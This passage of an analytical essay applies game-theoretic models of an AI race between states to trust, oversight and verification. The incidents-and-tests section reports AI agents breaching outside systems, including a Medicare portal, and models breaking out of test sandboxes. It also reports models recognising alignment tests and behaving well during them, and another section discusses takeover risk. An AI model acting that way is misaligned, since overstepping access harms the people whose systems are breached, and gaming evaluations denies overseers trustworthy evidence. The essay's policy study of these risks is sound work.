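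Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Washington could not check the boast, feared that it was behind, and built missiles quickly. If it had been sure it was hopelessly behind, it might have given up the race. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, launched in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, was a success everyone could see. It showed that the race was close, and the United States hurried its own satellite programme.

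These cases fit the model only loosely. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, years after learning it was ahead, so a laggard's fear cannot explain most of the build-up. The number of missiles is also a poor measure of how carefully anyone built them. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the cases to illustrate their model, and one example of each situation is not enough to test it.

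Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, and found that both states then take less care. This seems to contradict the previous section, where a second source of danger gave states more reason for restraint. The results differ because Emery-Xu and colleagues average the two states' safety levels. Counting the loser's care therefore reduces the weight of the winner's, and each state controls a smaller share of the total risk. The previous section's result is the better guide if the loser's tests add a danger of their own, as they would with AI agents that many countries run at once.

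### The model of Roussel and colleagues

In both of these models, a disaster is never worse than the triumph of a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues drop this restriction, which makes room for a state that would rather lose than risk a catastrophe. The winner's advantage *W* (a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*), the technological uncertainty *σ* and the safety level *s* (1 for a state that pauses, 0.85 for one that races) already determined what a state gains by racing alone. Two more quantities come in once the rivals are unequal and disasters count:

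- The capability gap, *Δ*, is the front-runner's advantage in computing power, research and economic size. It is zero when the rivals are equal.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, is measured against a safe win. If *C* is 3, a disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

Technological uncertainty, *σ*, is the reciprocal of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one of the two states always builds superintelligence, and *σ* only determines how much luck affects which one does, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

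If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*)). With *σ* at 0.1, a gap *Δ* of 0.2 gives it an 88 percent chance of winning. A state that races while the other does not again gets a boost *B* of 1.5, as if its capability had grown by 0.15.

Each state has two thresholds for *C*. Above its cooperation threshold, it pauses if its rival does. When the rivals are equal and the winner takes all (*W* = 1), a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, a gain of 0.32. But in 15 percent of its wins, it gets a disaster worth −*C* instead of a victory worth 1. The expected loss is 0.82 × 0.15 × (1 + *C*), which exceeds 0.32 when *C* is above about 1.6, so this is the cooperation threshold.

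Above its unilateral threshold, a state pauses even if its rival races. If *L* is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, the two thresholds are:

Cooperation threshold: *C* = *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

Unilateral threshold: *C* = *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1

For *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, they come to:

| | Equal rivals | Front-runner, gap of 0.2 | Laggard, gap of 0.2 |
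|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both make the same choice | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| Pauses if the rival pauses, when *C* is above | 1.6 | Any value | 3.6 |
| Pauses even if the rival races, when *C* is above | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

(The formula puts the front-runner's cooperation threshold at −0.4, so it pauses alongside a careful laggard even if a disaster is no worse than losing.)

Together, the thresholds produce four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

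| Outcome | Name in the model | Equal rivals | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | Preemption | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Only the laggard races | Subversion | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

The gap gives the two states different incentives because racing helps the laggard much more. If the laggard races alone, its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent. The front-runner's chance would rise only from 88 to 97 percent, and it would take on a 15 percent risk of disaster when it was already likely to win.

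The assurance game disappears once the gap exceeds about 0.13. At that gap, the front-runner has a 79 percent chance of winning if both states pause. Beyond it, whenever the laggard would pause alongside a careful front-runner, the front-runner would pause even without assurance. A large lead therefore rules out cases where both states want restraint but distrust alone prevents it.

The numbers depend heavily on the other quantities. If *σ* is 0.2 instead of 0.1, equal rivals need trust only when *C* is between 0.8 and 2.2. If *W* is 0.7 and *σ* stays at 0.1, they need it when *C* is between 0.8 and 5.9.

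Oddly, the laggard in the model never gives up. The further behind it falls, the higher its cooperation threshold climbs, towards 4.2. Its chance of winning becomes tiny, but so does its chance of causing a disaster, and the model assumes that racing costs nothing. In practice racing costs money, and a state with almost no hope of winning may prefer to spend it elsewhere. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Argentina and Brazil, which could build nuclear weapons but do not risk a race. They also cite *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which finds that a wide gap raises the risk between bitter enemies and lowers it between milder rivals. The Subversion world is therefore most believable when the laggard is hostile and still has a real chance of winning.

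### Risk, timing and the meaning of a pause

The surveys behind the 15 percent risk give a wide range of estimates. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent, while median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 percent. Fifteen percent is a reasonable choice within that range, but respondents were judging how AI would turn out overall, and the model requires an estimate of how much racing adds to the danger compared with pausing. The model also assumes that a state that pauses runs no risk.

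The choice matters even more because the model links speed to risk. The next table gives the two thresholds for equal rivals at other levels of risk, first with that link and then with the speed boost fixed at 1.5.

| Risk when racing | Thresholds with risk and speed linked | Thresholds with the boost held at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
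| 30% | 0.6 and 21.3 | 0.3 and 3.1 |

In the version that links risk to speed, doubling the risk from 15 to 30 percent makes a state much less willing to pause while its rival races, because the more dangerous rival is also much faster. With the boost held constant, doubling the risk makes the state more willing to pause. Oversight could follow either pattern, depending on how much time reviews take.

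Roussel and colleagues also have each state choose only once, and acknowledge that a sequence of moves would be more realistic. A race run only by the laggard looks much less alarming in Fudenberg and Koh's continuous model. When their firms pace themselves, the one behind always runs at full speed, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and then waits. The danger depends only on the more capable system, so the follower adds no risk until it catches up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a racing laggard can win in a single move. Which model is right depends on whether a front-runner would see the laggard catching up.

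Repeated choices also change the value of information. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm can hide its progress for a fixed time before releasing it. The longer the delay, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain a safe pace. Armstrong and colleagues warn about too much information, but the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns the race is close can only respond by cutting corners. If states can respond to each other, a state can also use information to make its own restraint depend on its rival's.

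The last difficulty is what "pause" means. Roussel and colleagues present their model as a moratorium on superintelligence, but if both states pause, one of them still wins and collects the full prize. The model is closer to two states that both build superintelligence carefully, which makes it more useful for studying oversight than the paper's title suggests. The prize also explains why the model doesn't match a short essay about the paper by Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven. *The Selfish Moratorium* says a moratorium becomes stable because the expected payoff of racing turns negative. In the model, racing alone is still worth about 0.5 at the threshold of 1.6, and a state stops there because a mutual pause is worth just as much.

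Suppose instead that a mutual pause meant that nobody built superintelligence, and that each state valued this at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing. A state that broke the pause would have no competitor, and if it was certain to build superintelligence, its expected payoff would be 0.85 − 0.15*C*. A state would therefore keep the pause only if *C* was above 2.3. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third choice, continuing development with more attention to safety. That choice would come closest to human oversight.

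### The falling-behind experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested whether people who fall behind become more reckless by pairing online participants as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and always earned 1.4 points more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end received 100 points, worth £2, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of Unsafe choices multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

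The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 338. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and 56 percent of the time in each of the other groups, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found almost no difference (a standardised effect of −0.03). The 10 percent group was also 69 percent South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the others, and the effect of the risk level was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics. A separate test of how much risk each person liked to take did not predict their choices either.

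The rival's last choice was the best predictor of whether a participant chose Unsafe. The odds were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both participants had chosen Safe, each extra step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was significant only when the regression included the participant's first choice, and then only barely. After participants had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates point the other way, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. All these patterns come from analyses that the researchers did not plan in advance.

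The rules may also explain part of the effect. Only a winner could suffer a setback, as *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) also emphasises. A player who expected to lose could therefore collect the extra 1.4 points each round without danger, so choosing Unsafe from behind need not show fear of losing. A state that falls behind in a race to superintelligence has no such protection, since a disaster caused by the winner would reach it too. An unsafe player also could not harm the rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people hold back from a risk that both sides share.

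Pham and colleagues ran the same game with language models in place of people, but the results are hard to interpret. Models that could recite the rules often lost track of the race or miscalculated payoffs, and some changed their choices when the researchers presented the same game differently. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to being ahead or behind.

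For states, the most useful result is that people tended to copy a rival's recklessness. Governments could plausibly do the same if they could see each other's choices. But the participants were anonymous strangers playing for £2 over about ten rounds, without intelligence agencies, allies or any way to negotiate, so the size of the effect can't tell us how Washington or Beijing would behave.

### What the laggard learns from a careful front-runner

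Roussel and colleagues' formulas can also show how a lead changes the required trust. In the following table, *C* is 4, *W* is still 1 and *σ* is still 0.1.

| Capability gap | Front-runner's required trust | Laggard's required trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 3% | 49% |
| 0.20 | None | 69% |

As the gap grows, the front-runner needs less confidence in the laggard to keep its own oversight, while the laggard needs more confidence in the front-runner to do the same. If the United States is ahead, American officials may therefore feel secure enough to be careful, and may wonder why China isn't satisfied. Nobody has measured the American lead on this scale, so the table shows only the direction of the effect.

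This gives some support to people who want democracies to lead because a lead leaves room for caution. With *C* at 3 and a gap of 0.2, the front-runner pauses, the laggard races, and the chance of disaster is 38 percent of 15 percent, or just under 6 percent. It falls to about 1 percent with a gap of 0.4, and would be 15 percent if the rivals were equal and didn't trust each other. But equal rivals who did trust each other would face no risk in this model, and a lead of 0.2 rules out that outcome.

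In this range, the front-runner's restraint has no effect on the laggard. Even if inspectors could prove that every American laboratory was keeping its oversight, the laggard would still race because it expects to lose a fair contest. A better offer to the loser could persuade it to hold back. At *C* = 3, the laggard holds back if *W* falls from 1 to about 0.88, meaning a safe loss is worth at least 0.12 to it instead of nothing. At *C* = 2, a safe loss must be worth about 0.34. The front-runner could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, but the laggard would have to believe that the front-runner would keep its promise after winning.

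If *C* is above 3.6, the laggard will hold back as long as it is confident that the front-runner will too. But the laggard can infer little about the front-runner's future behaviour from what it does now. With a gap of 0.2, a front-runner that pauses next to a careful laggard might put *C* at 10 or at 1. The laggard would find out which only when it caught up, because at parity a state that put *C* at 1 would race even against a careful rival. Restraint is better evidence of a state's intentions when the state's lead is small and keeping its oversight could make it lose the race.

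A front-runner may also fail to use its lead for caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which a state believes that its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If the state puts the chance of a safe system at 90 percent for itself and 80 percent for its rival, and a disaster would mean a loss of 100, the belief adds 10 to the value of going first. Both states can hold this belief, although at most one can be right. The laggard can't tell whether a front-runner is speeding up to protect the world or to dominate it.

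## How beliefs about misalignment change the choice

Governments cannot observe the probability that their AI will escape control, so they have to act on estimates, and two governments with the same interests can arrive at different ones. The models so far mostly treat the harm that loosening oversight adds (*c*) as a number both states know. In practice, each state's estimate of *c* depends on three beliefs about AI. A fourth belief, about the rival, determines whether a state has the trust it needs.

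### Four beliefs

A state has to judge:

- how likely loss of control is if it loosens oversight
- how bad loss of control would be
- how much of the risk oversight removes
- what the rival believes, and therefore what it will do

Multiplying the first three gives *c*. Suppose a state sees a 20 percent risk of disaster if it loosens oversight, would lose 200 in a disaster, and thinks good oversight removes half the risk. Then *c* is 0.2 × 200 × 0.5 = 20. If the gain from loosening (*g*) is 12, as in the earlier example, the state is in an assurance game and needs 60 percent trust. The table changes one belief at a time.

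| What the state believes | Risk if it loosens | Loss | Share of risk oversight removes | *c* | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 200 | 50% | 20 | Assurance game, 60% trust |
| Disaster is less likely | 10% | 200 | 50% | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Disaster is less bad | 20% | 100 | 50% | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Oversight does less | 20% | 200 | 25% | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
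| Oversight does more | 20% | 200 | 80% | 32 | Assurance game, 38% trust |

Public debate concentrates on likelihood and severity, but the effectiveness of oversight matters just as much.

Suppose State A holds the beliefs in the first row. State B wants the same things and is just as afraid of AI, but it thinks oversight removes only a fifth of the risk, so its *c* is 8. (The risk that remains even with oversight lowers all of a state's payoffs equally, so these figures omit it.) B expects 74 from loosening alone and 70 if both keep their oversight. It will loosen whatever A does. A foresees this, so it loosens too and gets 50, although it also valued mutual restraint at 70.

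Assurances from A don't help here because B never doubted A. Evidence that oversight works or a concession from A could change B's mind. If A gives B something worth 6 for as long as both keep their oversight, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, though each state must then be 86 percent confident that the other will keep its oversight.

### Common knowledge

Two states that both fear misalignment can still race if neither knows that the other is afraid. Suppose each puts *c* at 40, and so will keep its oversight strict if it is at least 30 percent confident that its rival will do the same. But each thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is equally worried, and an 80 percent chance that the rival puts *c* at 8 and will loosen oversight regardless. Neither can then be more than 20 percent confident of the other's restraint, so both loosen oversight.

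A's spies might discover that B is worried about misalignment. A would still have reason to loosen oversight if it thought B didn't know that A was worried too, because without that knowledge B would loosen its own. The fear has to be common knowledge, meaning that each state knows of it, knows that the other knows, and so on.

Public statements create common knowledge better than private messages do. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Worried employees could see from the statement how many others were worried, but the Chinese government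 could not learn from it what the US government believed.

Only the governments could do that. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in September 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agree not to risk losing control of AI, and said the deal would be "like a one-page document". Such a document could state that both leaders fear losing control, but it couldn't show how either of them weighs that fear against the benefits of leading in AI.

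### Reasons to exaggerate or hide fear

A state's claim to fear misalignment is weak evidence because the state benefits from its rival's caution even if it plans to loosen oversight itself. With *c* at 20, a state that loosens oversight gets 62 if its rival is careful and 50 if not. So it has reason to convince its rival that both sides are afraid. A state that is behind has an extra reason to stress the danger, since it can catch up if the front-runner slows down.

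A state may also hide its fear of misalignment to get a better bargain. In the example above, B would hold back for a concession worth a little over 4, while A could concede almost 8 before loosening oversight became its better option. If B knows how worried A is, it can ask for nearly 8.

Companies have similar motives. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his posts. Sceptics suspect that companies call their products dangerous to advertise them, but Coxon denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt". This is one person's account of private conversations, and outsiders cannot check it.

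### Trusting one's own engineers

A government can also be sincerely afraid of AI but think the danger lies mostly in other countries' laboratories. This belief makes winning seem more valuable, as the "Saviour's Trap" in the previous section describes, and it can also change which game the states are in. Suppose only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and an impartial observer would put the expected harm from a hasty win at 20 for either state. By that estimate, loosening alone is worth 68 and mutual restraint 70, so the states are in an assurance game.

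If each state instead estimates the harm at 8 if it wins hastily and 20 if its rival does, loosening alone seems worth about 76. Following a careless rival seems to gain the state 12 instead of 6, because it thinks it is replacing a dangerous winner with a safer one. Both states now see a prisoner's dilemma and loosen, and each gets 50 by the observer's estimate.

Some of this confidence is reasonable, since a state can inspect its own precautions but usually not its rival's. But its rival is in the same position. According to the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the two countries "each see the other as the problem".

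### What experts expect

Surveys of researchers are the most common source of estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, a 2023 survey that Roussel and colleagues drew on for their 15 percent risk. Respondents asked about future AI advances in general gave a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, while another group, asked only about such outcomes from a failure to control AI, gave 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes and cannot be more likely than all of them together, so the wording evidently affects the answers.

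Grace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite a related study in which college graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked about the risk. Only 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting.

Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of about 50 percent among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, most of whom had probably come because the subject interested them. By contrast, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3 percent of researchers worried most about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. The other researchers may still think the risk is substantial, because someone who sees a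 10 percent chance of extinction may worry more about something that is already happening.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the survey's question. Their agreement with many human experts adds little evidence, since the models learned from human writing.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, and the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Field concludes that better explanations are needed, but this link may exist because people who already worry about AI read more about its dangers. About nine in ten of the people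 he contacted did not reply, and most of his safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

Some of the disagreement is about whether oversight will work. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces one dispute to whether superintelligence will arrive gradually. If it does, engineers can improve their safeguards after each mistake. The pessimist answers that a system able to modify itself can escape any safeguard, and that people may not survive the first serious mistake. Two governments that side with different experts would value oversight differently, as A and B do above.

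None of these surveys measures how much human oversight would reduce the risk. The nearest substitute is a comparison of rapid and slow AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026, its panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put it at 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and at 0.08 percent and 2 percent if progress is slow.

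If loosening oversight added the same risk as rapid progress, *c* would be 8 percent of the loss by 2100. With *g* at 12, the game would be an assurance game if the loss exceeded 150, or one and a half times the first prize of 100. This threshold depends heavily on the leader's time horizon. For a leader who looks no further than 2030, the added risk would be less than 1 percentage point, and the loss would have to exceed 1,300. The comparison is rough because fast progress is not the same as weak oversight, and the forecast includes catastrophes that involve no loss of control.

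### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, later led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and run the world, and even a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

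A few days later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) likewise reports the three-year figure as conditional on AI companies taking no proactive steps. Because he says precautions would change the odds, his estimates are more useful for choosing between restraint and loosening than a single probability of doom would be.

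Christiano's estimates are still one man's judgement, and he stressed that he spoke as a private citizen. They are far above what the median expert on the forecasting panel expected by 2030, though the panel was asked about mass death, and people could lose control of AI without it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano admitted few people share his view that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft.

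In Patel's interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano justifies that pause by arguing that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed its use for safety, a rival might steal it. Even a state that shares his fear could therefore refuse to slow down at the most dangerous moment. Restraint would be easier before the system exists, but the evidence of danger would also be weaker then.

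### Incidents and tests

Some evidence of misalignment comes from actual incidents. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Hendrix (2026) notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents run by Anthropic and Meta also intruded on other organisations' systems that year, so the problem is not limited to one company.

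The 19 cases show that agents can exceed their instructions, but not how often. OpenAI decided what to publish, and a count means little without the number of tasks the agents completed. A rise in reports may reflect more agents or more candour rather than worse behaviour. A sceptic can also point out that people regained control each time, though a pessimist can reply that later systems will be more capable.

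An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he described its direct effects as minor. The case shows how slowly beliefs can adjust, although it is poor evidence of a coming takeover. If a friendly government can go three months without hearing about a breach of its own systems, a rival may know even less about what goes wrong in American laboratories.

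Safety test results seem more encouraging. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computer environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

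The difficulty is that the model often suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) quotes Christiano's warning that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

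Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose an official thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe model passes the test 97 percent of the time, and a dangerous one that does not recognise the test passes 60 percent of the time. A pass then lowers the probability of danger from 50 to 38 percent. If the dangerous model recognises the test and passes as often as the safe one, the probability stays at 50 percent after a pass.

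A sceptic could argue that a model may consider the possibility of a test without believing it or changing its behaviour. Test scenarios are often artificial, and noticing this may be a sign of intelligence rather than deceit. Researchers could check by comparing the model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. But if it suspects a test in 96 percent of cases, only 40 in every 1,000 would be free of suspicion. The sandbox figures and the British figure also come from different tests, so readers can't simply use one to discount the other.

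### Whether governments are growing more afraid

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely to serve their interests. They cite a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and a statement that year ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They also cite polls, including one in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause humanity's extinction. They list President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley Declaration and the founding of AI safety institutes as evidence that concern became policy.

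Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. An order or declaration may therefore reflect the beliefs of one administration rather than those of the state.

The evidence also fits the model poorly. Much of the alarm is about how likely a disaster is, whereas *C* measures only how bad it would be compared with a safe win. The same advances in AI can make leaders both more afraid and more impressed by what AI could do for the winner, so *C* can fall even as their fear grows.

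Polls from 2026 show how far public opinion can diverge from government policy. Hendrix compares five national surveys in which between 55 and 77 percent of American respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The highest figure came from a question about slowing or stopping AI development until its safety "can be evaluated", wording that invites agreement. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that, on a separate question, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

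Trump nevertheless rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The remark shows how much he values winning, but not how dangerous he thinks AI is. He also said the government could "put guardrails" on AI. Even a president who privately feared AI might want to sound confident to voters and to China.

Public concern can still change policy through elections. A president who thinks loss of control is unlikely may keep oversight because loosening it would lose him votes. A rival country would then have to judge whether that pressure will outlast the next election.

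Costly actions are better evidence of beliefs than words are, though they can be ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This cost an American company business and suggests that officials considered the models dangerous. But banning foreigners' access fits a fear of misuse by other countries better than a fear that Americans would lose control of the models.

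### Chinese statements on loss of control

Chinese officials acknowledge the danger in principle. In September 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that listed the possibility that future AI could copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. Xi Jinping has also mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI.

State media make a similar argument to foreign readers. In the English-language Global Times, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports Chinese experts' view that no winner can escape AI's risks. The experts criticise Washington for seeing AI as a winner-takes-all contest. Ten days later, as Xi was due to visit the United States, China Daily published *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026).

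These statements are encouraging if sincere, because the argument that even the winner would suffer is the premise of an assurance game. But China trails in the most advanced AI and would benefit if the United States slowed down, whether or not Beijing fears losing control of AI. State media also choose which experts to quote. The standards committee's framework is somewhat better evidence because it offers guidance to China's own developers, though listing a risk requires little sacrifice. None of these statements shows how much speed China would give up to avoid losing control, or how well it thinks oversight works.

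### What success in alignment would do

Better alignment makes each system safer, but it also makes loosening oversight more tempting. In the starting example, the risk is 20 percent if both states loosen oversight and 10 percent if both keep it. The next table lowers both risks by the same proportion and assumes that the states trust each other whenever trust can keep both from loosening oversight. Unlike the earlier payoffs, the payoffs in this table subtract the risk that remains with oversight.

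| Risk if both loosen | Risk if both restrain | *c* | Game | Resulting risk | Payoff to each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20 | Assurance game, 60% trust | 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 7.5% | 15 | Assurance game, 80% trust | 7.5% | 55 |
| 11% | 5.5% | 11 | Prisoner's dilemma | 11% | 48 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma | 5% | 60 |

A modest improvement in alignment helps, although it raises the required trust. With a larger improvement, in the third row, the states are no longer in an assurance game. Both loosen oversight, which leaves the risk slightly higher than before the improvement and both states worse off. The states gain despite racing only when alignment becomes much better, as in the last row.

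If the states already distrust each other and are racing, every improvement helps because there is no restraint to lose. At the start they would face a 20 percent risk and get 30 each, so even the third row would be a large gain. A possible perverse effect is therefore no reason to stop alignment research.

Progress on safety can reduce the value of oversight by making systems safe without supervision, or increase it by helping people detect and correct bad behaviour. If oversight removed 80 percent of the original risk instead of half, mutual restraint would require less trust and leave a risk of only 4 percent.

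False confidence would be worse than partial success. Suppose states conclude from reassuring tests that the risk of loosening has fallen from 20 to 10 percent, when the models have only learned to recognise the tests. Each state now puts *c* at 10 and loosens its oversight, and the actual risk rises from 10 percent to 20. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, so governments may have to decide whether to relax oversight before they can tell real progress from good test results.

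## Verification, retaliation and sabotage

Confidence that a rival will show restraint can sustain a state's own restraint in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring can help in both games if a state that discovers cheating can respond before the race ends.

A small addition to the RAND model shows how. Suppose one state loosens oversight, and its rival notices with probability *d* and loosens too, early enough to cancel the speed advantage. The cheat then keeps its gain *g* only with probability 1 − *d*, but the shared harm *c* remains. The required trust falls from *g*/*c* to

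(1 − *d*) × *g*/*c*

With *g* at 12 and *c* at 20, a state needs 60 percent trust without monitoring and 30 percent if its rival would notice half of all violations in time. With *c* at 8, the game stays a prisoner's dilemma until *d* exceeds one third, and the required trust is 50 percent when *d* reaches two thirds. If timely detection were certain, a state would need no trust.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reach the same conclusion about weapons. With enough monitoring, cheating brings an immediate response, so it doesn't matter what the other side wants. This partly answers Jervis's warning that inspection cannot guarantee a rival's later intentions. It also raises the question of why states sign so few arms control agreements even though they spent about 2.2 percent of world output on their armed forces in 2016.

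### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspections reveal too much. An inspector who confirms that a military base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal needs enough transparency to expose cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level of transparency meets both conditions.

In their model, one state can secretly try to arm, and the other offers it a better settlement if it refrains. In each period, an attempt succeeds with probability *λ*, and monitoring catches an unfinished attempt with probability *τ*. If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, the state complies when

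(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × reward for complying ≥ *λ* × gain from new arms − cost of trying

Suppose the reward is 20, new arms would be worth 50, and an attempt costs 1. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring must catch at least 11 percent of unfinished attempts, and that minimum rises to 31 percent if the chance is 20 percent. The faster a state can turn cheating into a military advantage, the more closely others have to watch it. An agreement on AI would therefore become harder to monitor as AI speeds up its own development.

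States can sometimes verify arms agreements through spying and satellites, without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because their intelligence services could count them. Agreements on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, but Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own military weaknesses.

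Iraq suffered most from this conflict between transparency and security. It had suspended its programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspectors can learn only whether a state is cheating, however tempting it is to cheat. AI laboratories are far from meeting that condition, because someone who checks whether people review each training run may also see the laboratory's algorithms, military applications and security weaknesses. The front-runner has the most to lose from this, since a rival that steals its methods can catch up.

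### Telling one use from another

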